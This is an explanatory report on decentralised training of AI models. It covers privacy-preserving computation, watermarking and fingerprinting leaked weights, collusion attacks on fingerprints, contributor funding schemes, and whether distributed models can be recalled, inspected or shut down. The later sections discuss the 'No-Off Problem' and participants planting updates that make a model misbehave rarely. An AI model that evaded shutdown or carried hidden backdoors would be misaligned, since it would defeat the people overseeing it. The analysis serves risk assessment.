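| *a* | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *b* | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| *a* × *b* | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The servers tell each other their parts of *weight* − *a* and *input* − *b*. Both differences turn out to be −2. They reveal nothing about the weight or the input, because neither server knows *a* or *b*. The product is then

$$ab + (-2)b + (-2)a + (-2)(-2)$$

Each server computes its part of this sum, and server A also adds the last term, 4. Server A gets 13 + 2 − 4 + 4 = 15, and server B gets 7 − 10 − 6 = −9. The two parts add up to 6, the correct product, and the servers can use them in the next calculation without combining them.

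These calculations are much simpler than homomorphic encryption, but the servers have to communicate constantly. With the method above, each server sends at least one number per weight at every training step. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, that is 288 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which would take more than six hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Other protocols send less but also need frequent exchanges, whereas DiLoCo makes training over home connections possible by having nodes communicate infrequently.

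The method also depends on who runs the servers. Sav and colleagues report that existing systems for training neural networks this way use two, three or four servers, and often assume that most of them are honest. Two rival companies might be trusted not to combine their parts, but in an open network one person could run all the servers under different names and put the whole model together. Adding servers makes collusion harder, but it doesn't divide the work as data parallelism does, because every server has to process its own part of every weight.

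### Speed or protection from the owner

TEEs and POSEIDON differ enormously in both speed and the trust they require:

| | TEEs with GPUs | POSEIDON |
|---|---|---|
| What the group must trust | The chip makers, the approved program and everyone with physical access to a node | That everyone follows the protocol and at least one participant never pools its key share |
| Slowdown in training | 11% to 24% on eight GPUs in one machine | More than a thousandfold |
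| Largest model in the tests above | About 43 billion parameters, in a speed test | About 55,000 weights trained under encryption |

Ten hospitals that want a small classifier could train it with POSEIDON in an afternoon and keep it secret even from one another. If they wanted a language model, they would have to use TEEs and agree on a data centre that none of them controls.

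## Can a leaked copy be traced to the participant who leaked it?

A group that can't stop its members from copying the model may still be able to find out who leaked it, if each copy carries a hidden mark. A *watermark* is the same in every copy and shows that a model came from a particular training run. A *fingerprint* differs from copy to copy and shows whose copy leaked. (Some papers call both of them watermarks.)

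Fingerprints work well in experiments where a trusted server sends each participant its own version of the model. In a run like Covenant-72B, all nodes finish a round with the same weights, so nothing in a leaked copy identifies the node that leaked it.

### Two ways to mark a model

One method trains the model to give unusual answers to secret inputs, called *triggers*. For example, an image classifier might learn to label a certain pattern of noise as an aeroplane. The owner can test a suspected copy by sending it the triggers, even if it is only available through a website.

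The other method hides a string of bits in the weights, so the owner needs the weights to read it. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, multiply some of the weights *W* by a secret key matrix *A* and take the sign of each result as one bit of the fingerprint *F*:

$$\mathrm{sgn}(AW) = F$$

Suppose three weights are 0.40, −0.10 and 0.30, and one row of the key is (1, 2, −1). The weighted sum is 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, which gives a bit of −1. If that bit of the fingerprint should be +1, a little extra training can move the weights to 0.45, −0.05 and 0.30, which raises the sum to 0.05. Without the key, a thief doesn't know which combinations of weights carry the bits.

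### The odds of a false match

An unrelated model will give some of the right answers by luck. Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *WAFFLE*, used 100 trigger images spread evenly over ten classes, so a model that had never seen them should get about 10 right. The probability of getting at least *k* of *n* triggers right, with a chance *p* for each, is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

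For *n* = 100, *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 47, this probability is about 4 in 10²¹. Tekgul and colleagues set their threshold at 47 and gave a more cautious limit of about 5 in 10²⁰. An unrelated model might not guess at random, but even one that put every noisy image in the same class would get only 10 right.

A fingerprint test also has to allow for the number of suspects. An unrelated model has about a 5 in 100 billion chance of matching at least 100 bits of a 128-bit fingerprint. If the owner compares the model with the fingerprints of 70 participants, the chance of at least one such match is about 4 in a billion.

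Once the owner has confirmed the shared watermark, FedTracker selects the participant whose fingerprint fits best, without requiring the fit to pass a threshold. It would therefore identify a participant as the leaker even if the copy had leaked from the server.

### From watermarks to fingerprints

Three early systems show how the field moved from proving ownership to finding the leaker:

| System | Who adds the mark | Identifies the leaker | Participants in tests | Loss of accuracy |
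|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | Server | No | 100 | 0.17% |
| FedIPR | Each participant | No | 5 to 100 | Up to about 2% |
| FedTracker | Server | Yes | 10 to 50 | Under 1% |

In WAFFLE, the server retrains the averaged model on the triggers after every round. When the server marked the model only before training, the final models got just 27% of the triggers right on handwritten digits and 15% on photographs. If the server marked it only at the end, a thief who had kept the previous round's copy would have an unmarked model.

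Tekgul and colleagues assumed that each thief had little data, and under that assumption the mark was hard to remove. After one participant had fine-tuned the model for 100 passes over their own data, it still got at least 96% of the triggers right. *Pruning*, which deletes the smallest weights, removed the mark only when it also lowered the model's accuracy by more than five percentage points. Tekgul and colleagues concluded that someone with more than 10% of the training data could remove the mark without harming the model. Covenant-72B was trained mostly on public text, so a thief wouldn't have lacked data.

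*FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lets each participant add its own mark during local training. The server averages the updates into one model that contains everyone's marks. Any participant can use its mark to prove that it helped to train a leaked model, but nobody can tell from the marks who leaked it. The weights also have limited room for marks. If ten participants each put 100 bits into the same 600 weights, *FedIPR* guarantees only that at least 80% of the bits will be readable. The marks survived the noise that differential privacy adds to updates, with detection rates of 91% to 98%.

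FedTracker avoids the problem of a single shared model by having the server add a different fingerprint to each participant's copy before sending it. Shao and colleagues traced every copy to the correct participant. Neither thirty passes of fine-tuning nor rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the fingerprints much. Pruning the marked layers ruined the model before it prevented tracing.

They also found that WAFFLE cut the accuracy of a classifier with batch normalisation from 87% to 28%. Batch normalisation is a common type of layer that rescales its inputs using statistics of the training data. FedTracker avoids this damage by freezing those layers while it adds the shared watermark.

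### Fingerprints for language models

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, give each participant's copy of a language model a different trigger word. When the word appears in a question, the model adds a fixed phrase to its answer. The server trains one token vector that produces this effect, then replaces the vector for the trigger word in each copy with it. In Llama 2 7B, this changes only 4,096 numbers. With ten participants, the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and accuracy usually fell by no more than 1% to 2%.

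The method is designed for fine-tuning that trains only small add-ons and leaves the token vectors unchanged. A run like Covenant-72B trains all the weights, including the token vectors, so the mark might fade.

The mark also looks easy to remove. Two participants could compare their token vectors to find the ones that differ, and each would have a clean version of the other's marked vector. If the original model is public, as Llama 2 is, one participant could do the same by comparing its copy with the published weights. Zhao and colleagues assume that participants don't know about the marks and don't collude.

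### Combining copies

Participants who collude can defeat ordinary trigger fingerprints without knowing where the marks are. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of two participants' copies of an image classifier. The averaged model was still accurate but had lost most of its response to the triggers. This attack needs no data and very little computing, and one person can carry it out by joining under two names.

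Their defence uses *Tardos codes*, which were designed to identify people who combine marked copies. All participants get the same triggers, but each gets its own random list of answers. If a leaked model gives an answer from a participant's list, that participant's suspicion score rises, and rare answers count for more. For an answer that each participant had a probability *p* of receiving, the changes are

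$$\text{match: } +\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad \text{no match: } -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With *p* = 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent participant matches a tenth of the time, so its score changes by an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. Over 250 triggers, guilty participants' scores rise well above everyone else's.

This works only if the merged model gives an answer that at least one colluder's copy gives, and an averaged neural network often gives a different one. In BlackCATT, the server therefore simulates mergers during training and adjusts the copies and the trigger images until the average of two copies gives an answer from one of their lists.

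In tests with 20 participants, the tracing method caught at least one colluder in all 100 trials with two colluders. With five colluders, it caught at least one in every trial on one classifier but caught none in 54% of trials on another. No trial produced a false accusation when the false accusation rate was limited to one in a million, as intended. When the researchers raised the limit to 10% to test it, the method accused a participant 8.4% of the time when checking unrelated models.

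A copy stolen early in training is harder to trace. On the first classifier, copies from round 250 of 1,500 were almost as accurate as the final ones (68.9% against 70.2%), but the final triggers missed two colluders 72% of the time. Triggers saved from round 250 missed them only 8% of the time, so an organiser should keep the triggers from earlier rounds.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers an owner who shares 2,048 copies of a language model. Each copy has a 24.3% chance of containing any given secret question and answer. Suppose three colluders run their copies side by side and suppress every answer on which they differ. Of 2,048 secret questions, about 29 will be in all three copies and get the same answer from each. An innocent participant's copy will contain only about seven of those 29. The paper reports almost perfect detection against three colluders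 with more than 2,048 questions. The number of questions needed rises slowly with the number of copies, but faster with the number of colluders.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such codes identify colluders only after they have made a merged model, and looks for ways to prevent collusion. An older approach is to make copies that work badly when merged. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues rule this out for joint training because participants must be able to use one another's updates. Data-parallel training relies on averaging, so it can't use copies that work badly when averaged.

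### Identical replicas

Most fingerprinting systems need a trusted server to prepare each copy. *FedOT* (2026), which is for image generators, and *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025), which reserves part of the weights for the marks, both use one. Covenant-72B had no such server, and its nodes updated their own replicas.

Even with identical replicas, an organiser can work out when a copy leaked by comparing it with saved checkpoints. *FedCIP* (2023) builds this timing information into the watermark, which combines the marks of the participants in each training cycle. But if the final model leaks, the suspects include everyone who was present at the end and anyone who used the public updates to keep an older copy current.

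The organiser could instead give each participant a slightly different starting copy. If participant *r* starts with the common weights plus a small mark *m*_r, and every node then subtracts the same corrections, the mark stays in place:

$$\theta_r^{(T)} = \theta^{(T)} + m_r$$

For example, two nodes might start with 0.501 and 0.499 for a weight whose common value is 0.500. After both subtract a correction of 0.04, they have 0.461 and 0.459, which still differ by 0.002. BlackCATT uses the same principle, averaging only the changes that participants make and adding the average to each copy.

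The organiser would have to keep the common starting weights secret. If they came from a published seed, anyone could combine them with the public updates to get an unmarked model. Two participants could also average their copies, which in the example gives the unmarked value of 0.460. The marks would therefore need a code that resists collusion. *ZK-Trace* (2026) warns that the guarantees of such codes don't directly cover the errors in reading the marks that averaging causes in joint training.

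Giving each node a different copy can also disrupt training, because each node computes its update for a slightly different model. In BlackCATT, where the server keeps strengthening the marks, some copies drifted so far apart that the shared updates became useless or harmful. BlackCATT fixed this by training all the copies to respond alike to 500 unrelated paintings. Doing something similar for Covenant-72B would mean storing and repeatedly training at least 70 copies, or about 10 terabytes of weights. Small, fixed marks would probably cause less trouble, but nobody appears to have tested them in a large language-model run.

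Covenant-72B's validator could probably still judge whether an update lowered the loss, since tiny differences in the starting weights should hardly affect the result. Stricter checks would be harder, because nodes could no longer prove they were up to date by publishing matching checksums of their weights, and a validator that wanted to repeat a node's calculation exactly would need that node's own copy. A dishonest validator could then leak the copy and frame its owner. The server could do the same in the other systems, and *ZK-Trace* notes that existing fingerprints aren't tied to any secret that only the participant knows.

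### From a leaked copy to a culprit

Tracing can begin only after someone finds the leaked model, so a company that uses a stolen copy internally may never be caught. A thief who offers the model through a website can try to recognise and refuse the triggers. In one of Tekgul and colleagues' tests, a single participant's filter caught 64% of the trigger images and rejected only 0.8% of ordinary ones. At most 36 triggers would get through, below the threshold of 47. When participants had very different data, the filter was useless because it rejected 53% of ordinary images.

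A fingerprint identifies a copy but may not identify the thief. If an outsider breaks into a hospital's node and publishes the model, the fingerprint points to the hospital. Among hospitals that have signed a contract, a fingerprint would at least show where to start investigating and give the organiser evidence that a contract alone doesn't provide.

In an open network, the fingerprint may lead only to an abandoned account. The organiser could require a deposit and keep it after a leak, but this would deter only thieves who valued the model at less than the deposit. Someone would also have to judge the evidence. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) proposes that the whole community vote on who owns a disputed model. If the community also voted on accusations of leaking, a thief with enough fake accounts could win the vote.

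According to Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, researchers often consider a 50% chance of being caught enough to deter colluders. That may be true of a company with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous participant can open another account. Catching the leaker also doesn't make the model secret again. The excludability ratio stays close to zero because the leaked copy works as well as the original and other people can keep copying it.

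## Should the weights be kept from participants at all?

Keeping a model from the people who train it makes training slower, harder to check or dependent on special hardware, so a project needs a good reason to try. Pluralis has a commercial reason. It wants participants to earn money from the model, and few customers will pay for access if any participant can give the model away. Other projects plan to publish their weights or give every member a copy, so they don't need to hide the weights from participants.

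Whether participants hold the full weights also affects people outside the project. Nobody can recall a model once many people have copies, but a model that exists only in pieces across a network is hard to inspect or switch off.

### Paying contributors with ownership shares

Contributors have to pay for chips and electricity. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, by Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, argues that volunteers will never supply enough of either for the largest models. It notes that Meta used 16,000 H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model.

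He also rejects two other ways of paying for a run. Grants can work, as they did for BLOOM, an open language model that about 1,000 researchers trained for roughly €3 million, but the funders decide what gets trained, and each grant pays for only one run. The other is to pay contributors a fixed rate for their computing, but then someone has to raise all the money in advance, and contributors have no reason to care whether the model is good.

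Long proposes paying them with shares in the model instead:

1. A designer proposes a model and trains it alone for a while, which earns the designer an early stake.
2. Others join if they expect the finished model to be worth more than their computing costs. They receive *credentials* in proportion to their verified work.
3. The finished model stays divided among the nodes, which answer a question only if the user presents a credential. Contributors can sell theirs to users.
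4. Each credential works once. After someone uses it, the network issues a new one to the original contributor, who can sell that too.

Early contributors take more risk because nobody yet knows whether the model will work. Long suggests giving them more for the same amount of computing, for example by weighting each contribution by the model's loss at the time. If contributor *i* supplies computing *c* at time *t*, when the loss is *L*, that contributor's share is

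$$s_i = \frac{\sum_t L_t\,c_{i,t}}{\sum_j \sum_t L_t\,c_{j,t}}$$

With three contributors, the shares might look like this:

| Contributor joins | Computing supplied | Loss at the time | Share of computing | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 units | 8 | 8% | 20% |
| Midway | 30 units | 4 | 25% | 30% |
| Late | 80 units | 2.5 | 67% | 50% |

The scheme fails if anyone gets a complete copy of the weights. Long (2024) explains in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that running a model in one data centre costs less than running it across a scattered network. Someone with a copy could therefore undercut the network's price, which would make the credentials nearly worthless. This is why Pluralis wants a high excludability ratio.

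Ownership gives contributors only a weak reason to do honest work. A participant who owns 1% of the model and submits fake updates saves the whole cost of computing real ones but bears only 1% of the damage. Long accepts that the network would have to check the work, and wrote in 2024 that there was no effective way to prove the work had been done for the largest models. He suggests instead that contributors put down a deposit and lose it if they fail a spot check, which means they would need capital as well as computers.

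Pluralis doesn't appear to have tried the ownership scheme. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $7.6 million from investors but had no product. It has since completed three public training runs. The latest was a test of new software in September 2026, which trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. None of these runs shows whether contributors would finance a large model in return for a share of its future sales.

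### Open weights paid for in other ways

A participant who kept a replica of Covenant-72B took nothing from the project. Covenant AI had no sales to protect, and Lidin and colleagues released both the finished model and intermediate versions under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially.

The Bittensor blockchain paid contributors to Covenant-72B in tokens. Covenant-72B therefore shows that people will contribute to a fairly large run for pay, without owning any part of the model. But someone has to fund those payments, and a token's price can fall or its issuer can stop paying.

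Covenant AI says this happened to it within weeks of announcing the model. In April 2026 it left Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to its projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The price of Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. Steeves responded but did not address the accusations. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that an open project can depend heavily on a funder even when nobody controls its model.

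It is uncertain whether either kind of funding could pay for much larger runs. Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to estimate how much computing a decentralised network might attract: Folding@home, which asked volunteers to simulate proteins for medical research, and Bitcoin, which pays the people who run its machines.

| Project | Resources | Training run these could support | Compared with Covenant-72B |
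|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second | 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days | About 40 times as large |
| Bitcoin | $30 billion of equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ operations | About 6,000 times as large |

The first would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, and the second would be enough for one of the largest runs of late 2025. Epoch AI treats these as reference points, not forecasts. Based on them, it thinks today's largest decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold in the coming years, although the leading companies' training runs are growing too.

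Long also argues for paying contributors by pointing to Bitcoin's electricity use, which he says averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw. This comparison overstates the potential of paying contributors, because AI chips cost far more per watt than Bitcoin machines. Epoch AI estimates that the $30 billion invested in Bitcoin equipment would pay for an AI data centre of only about one gigawatt.

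Bitcoin also doesn't support Long's case for secrecy. Its miners earn a coin they can sell, much like Covenant-72B's contributors, and don't own a share in anything secret. The comparison suggests that payment attracts far more computing than goodwill does, but not that the payment has to come from selling access to a hidden model.

Long's argument is strongest for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, since few funders would spend that much and then give the result away. Many projects may never need models that expensive. The Decentralization Research Center, a policy research group, studied nearly thirty alternatives to concentrated AI and reported in October 2026 that these alternatives don't depend on matching the most advanced models.

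### Project Tapestry gives every partner a copy

An organisation that wants to use a model itself may be willing to pay for training even if it can never sell access. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 members, is relying on this. Its *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a plan for countries, companies and research institutions to train a model together under the slogan "one base model, many owners".

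A central team sends the shared model to all partners. Each partner trains it on its own data and returns an update, which the team reviews and combines with the others before sending out an improved version. Partners can also adapt the model to their own language or industry and keep the result for themselves.

Tapestry's partners worry less about someone taking the model than about losing access to it. In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), chief architect Christopher Nguyễn says, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wants the system's design to guarantee continued access, because partners can't rely on policy alone. Long also wants a technical guarantee rather than a contractual one, but his would prevent participants from getting the model. A country with a full copy of the model can leave Tapestry and keep using it, whereas a Pluralis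 contributor would depend on the network staying up.

The plan leaves a free-rider problem. The AI Alliance lists access to improved models among the benefits of contributing, but it has also promised an open-source base model, which non-contributors could use too. Partners would still get a say in how the project is run and a model trained on data from their own country or industry. Whether those benefits justify contributing probably depends on how badly existing models serve them.

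Tapestry does need data privacy. Some partners may allow the group to train on their data but not to redistribute it, while others will keep their data local and return only updates. The AI Alliance says no raw training data leaves a partner's node, but the updates can still reveal some of it. The project's security group is therefore considering secure aggregation, differential privacy and TEEs, according to the AI Alliance's technical website.

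These protections may conflict with other parts of the plan. The central team wants to review individual updates and remove bad ones, which secure aggregation would prevent unless the review took place inside a TEE. Removing an update from the next version doesn't remove it from copies that partners already have. And if the shared model memorises documents that partners aren't allowed to redistribute, every new copy of the model redistributes them. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler, who works on the project's architecture, calls preventing memorisation of private data one of the hard parts.

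The first results, published in September 2026, came from two small trials across India, Australia and the United States. Halving the number of times the sites merged their models made the result about a third worse, even with the same total training. This matters for privacy because each merge gives an attacker another update to study. The Indian site had faster equipment than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Partners with unequal resources may therefore learn less from one another than the plan suggests.

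The AI Alliance hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempt a much larger one from summer 2027, if it can find enough computing power, data and money. It has yet to show that partners will pay for a model that rivals the best commercial ones.

### Can anyone recall a model or switch it off?

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could spread advanced AI to more people and make dangerous models harder to shut down. They also see a benefit in preventing a few companies from gaining too much power, and take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve.

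A model can't be recalled once participants hold full replicas. If Covenant-72B had turned out to be dangerous, Covenant AI could have deleted its own copy but not the ones on participants' machines. Anyone with the weights can also train away a model's safeguards. Long argues that a network whose participants can't extract the model is safer in this respect, because many of them would have to agree to any change. That helps only if most participants object to the change, and they may approve it if they stand to earn more from a model without safeguards.

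Shutting down a model is a different problem from recalling its weights. Kryś and colleagues point out that someone with a copy of the weights still needs expensive computing to run the model for large numbers of people. That computing is usually in data centres, where a government can intervene. A network that runs the model on many privately owned machines could remove this point of control.

Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his own proposal. The model keeps running as long as enough nodes remain online. Participants who leave give up their income, and the same income attracts replacements. During training, outsiders could try to ruin a dangerous model by joining and sending bad updates, but the better the network detects cheating, the less likely this is to work. Bad updates also wouldn't stop a finished model that is only answering questions. As a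 last resort, Long mentions physically disrupting the communication infrastructure.

A divided model is easier to shut down, because it can't run if any stage is missing. In a network of 320 nodes, with 32 stages and ten replicas of each, shutting down the ten nodes that hold one stage would stop the model. If every node held the full model, all 320 would have to shut down. This advantage disappears if someone has saved a copy of the missing stage, and a network designed to survive failures would probably keep one.

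Pluralis could have stopped its 8-billion-parameter run at any time, because only its own machines held the first and last stages. The company is moving away from this central control. In its September 2026 test, nodes sent activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers, as in the earlier run.

### Can anyone inspect the model?

In *A Third Path* (Long, 2025), Pluralis's founder claims that his approach makes models much easier to audit than publishing their weights does. Most companies that release weights keep their training data and code secret, while a Pluralis model's data and code would be public. Outsiders could look for harmful material in the training data or criticise the design before training finished.

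But knowing the recipe doesn't show what the model learned. A participant might have slipped in updates that make it misbehave in rare situations, and examiners would be more likely to find this if they could study the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, which Long co-wrote, concedes that its method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights. It adds that this rules out some safety evaluations and could help people run harmful AI services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

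The paper suggests that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements. This would help outsiders spot problems that show up in the model's answers. But participants earn money from the model, so they have a reason to overlook problems that would reduce its sales.

A scrambled model can still be inspected if enough participants cooperate. All the current stages fit together, so an examiner would have the complete model if one owner of each stage sent its weights at the same moment. With 32 stages, this takes up to 32 owners. But the same owners could also assemble the model for themselves, so making it easier to hand over the weights for inspection also makes theft easier. An examiner could reduce the risk by assembling the model inside a TEE in a secure data centre and releasing only the test results.

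### Participants, the public and examiners

A project can share its model with participants and still keep it secret from the public. Hospitals might each hold a copy of a model trained on patient records but agree not to publish it, since it could reveal some of those records. A project can't keep a public model from participants, because they can download it like anyone else.

Outside inspection is compatible with both kinds of secrecy, provided that someone has the power to let an examiner in:

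| Project | Do participants get the full model? | Does the public get it? | Who can show the weights to an examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's proposed network | No | No | One owner of each stage, acting together |
| Covenant-72B | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Tapestry's shared model | Yes | Yes, under current plans | Anyone, once it is public |
| A Tapestry partner's own version | Only that partner | If the partner publishes it | That partner |
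| Hospitals sharing a private model | Yes | No | Any hospital, if their agreement allows it |

Only Pluralis's network needs to keep the shared model from the people who train it. It is also the only one in which no single participant can show an examiner the whole model, so a government that wanted to inspect it would have to secure the right to do so before training began. Afterwards, it might have to find and persuade dozens of anonymous owners in different countries.
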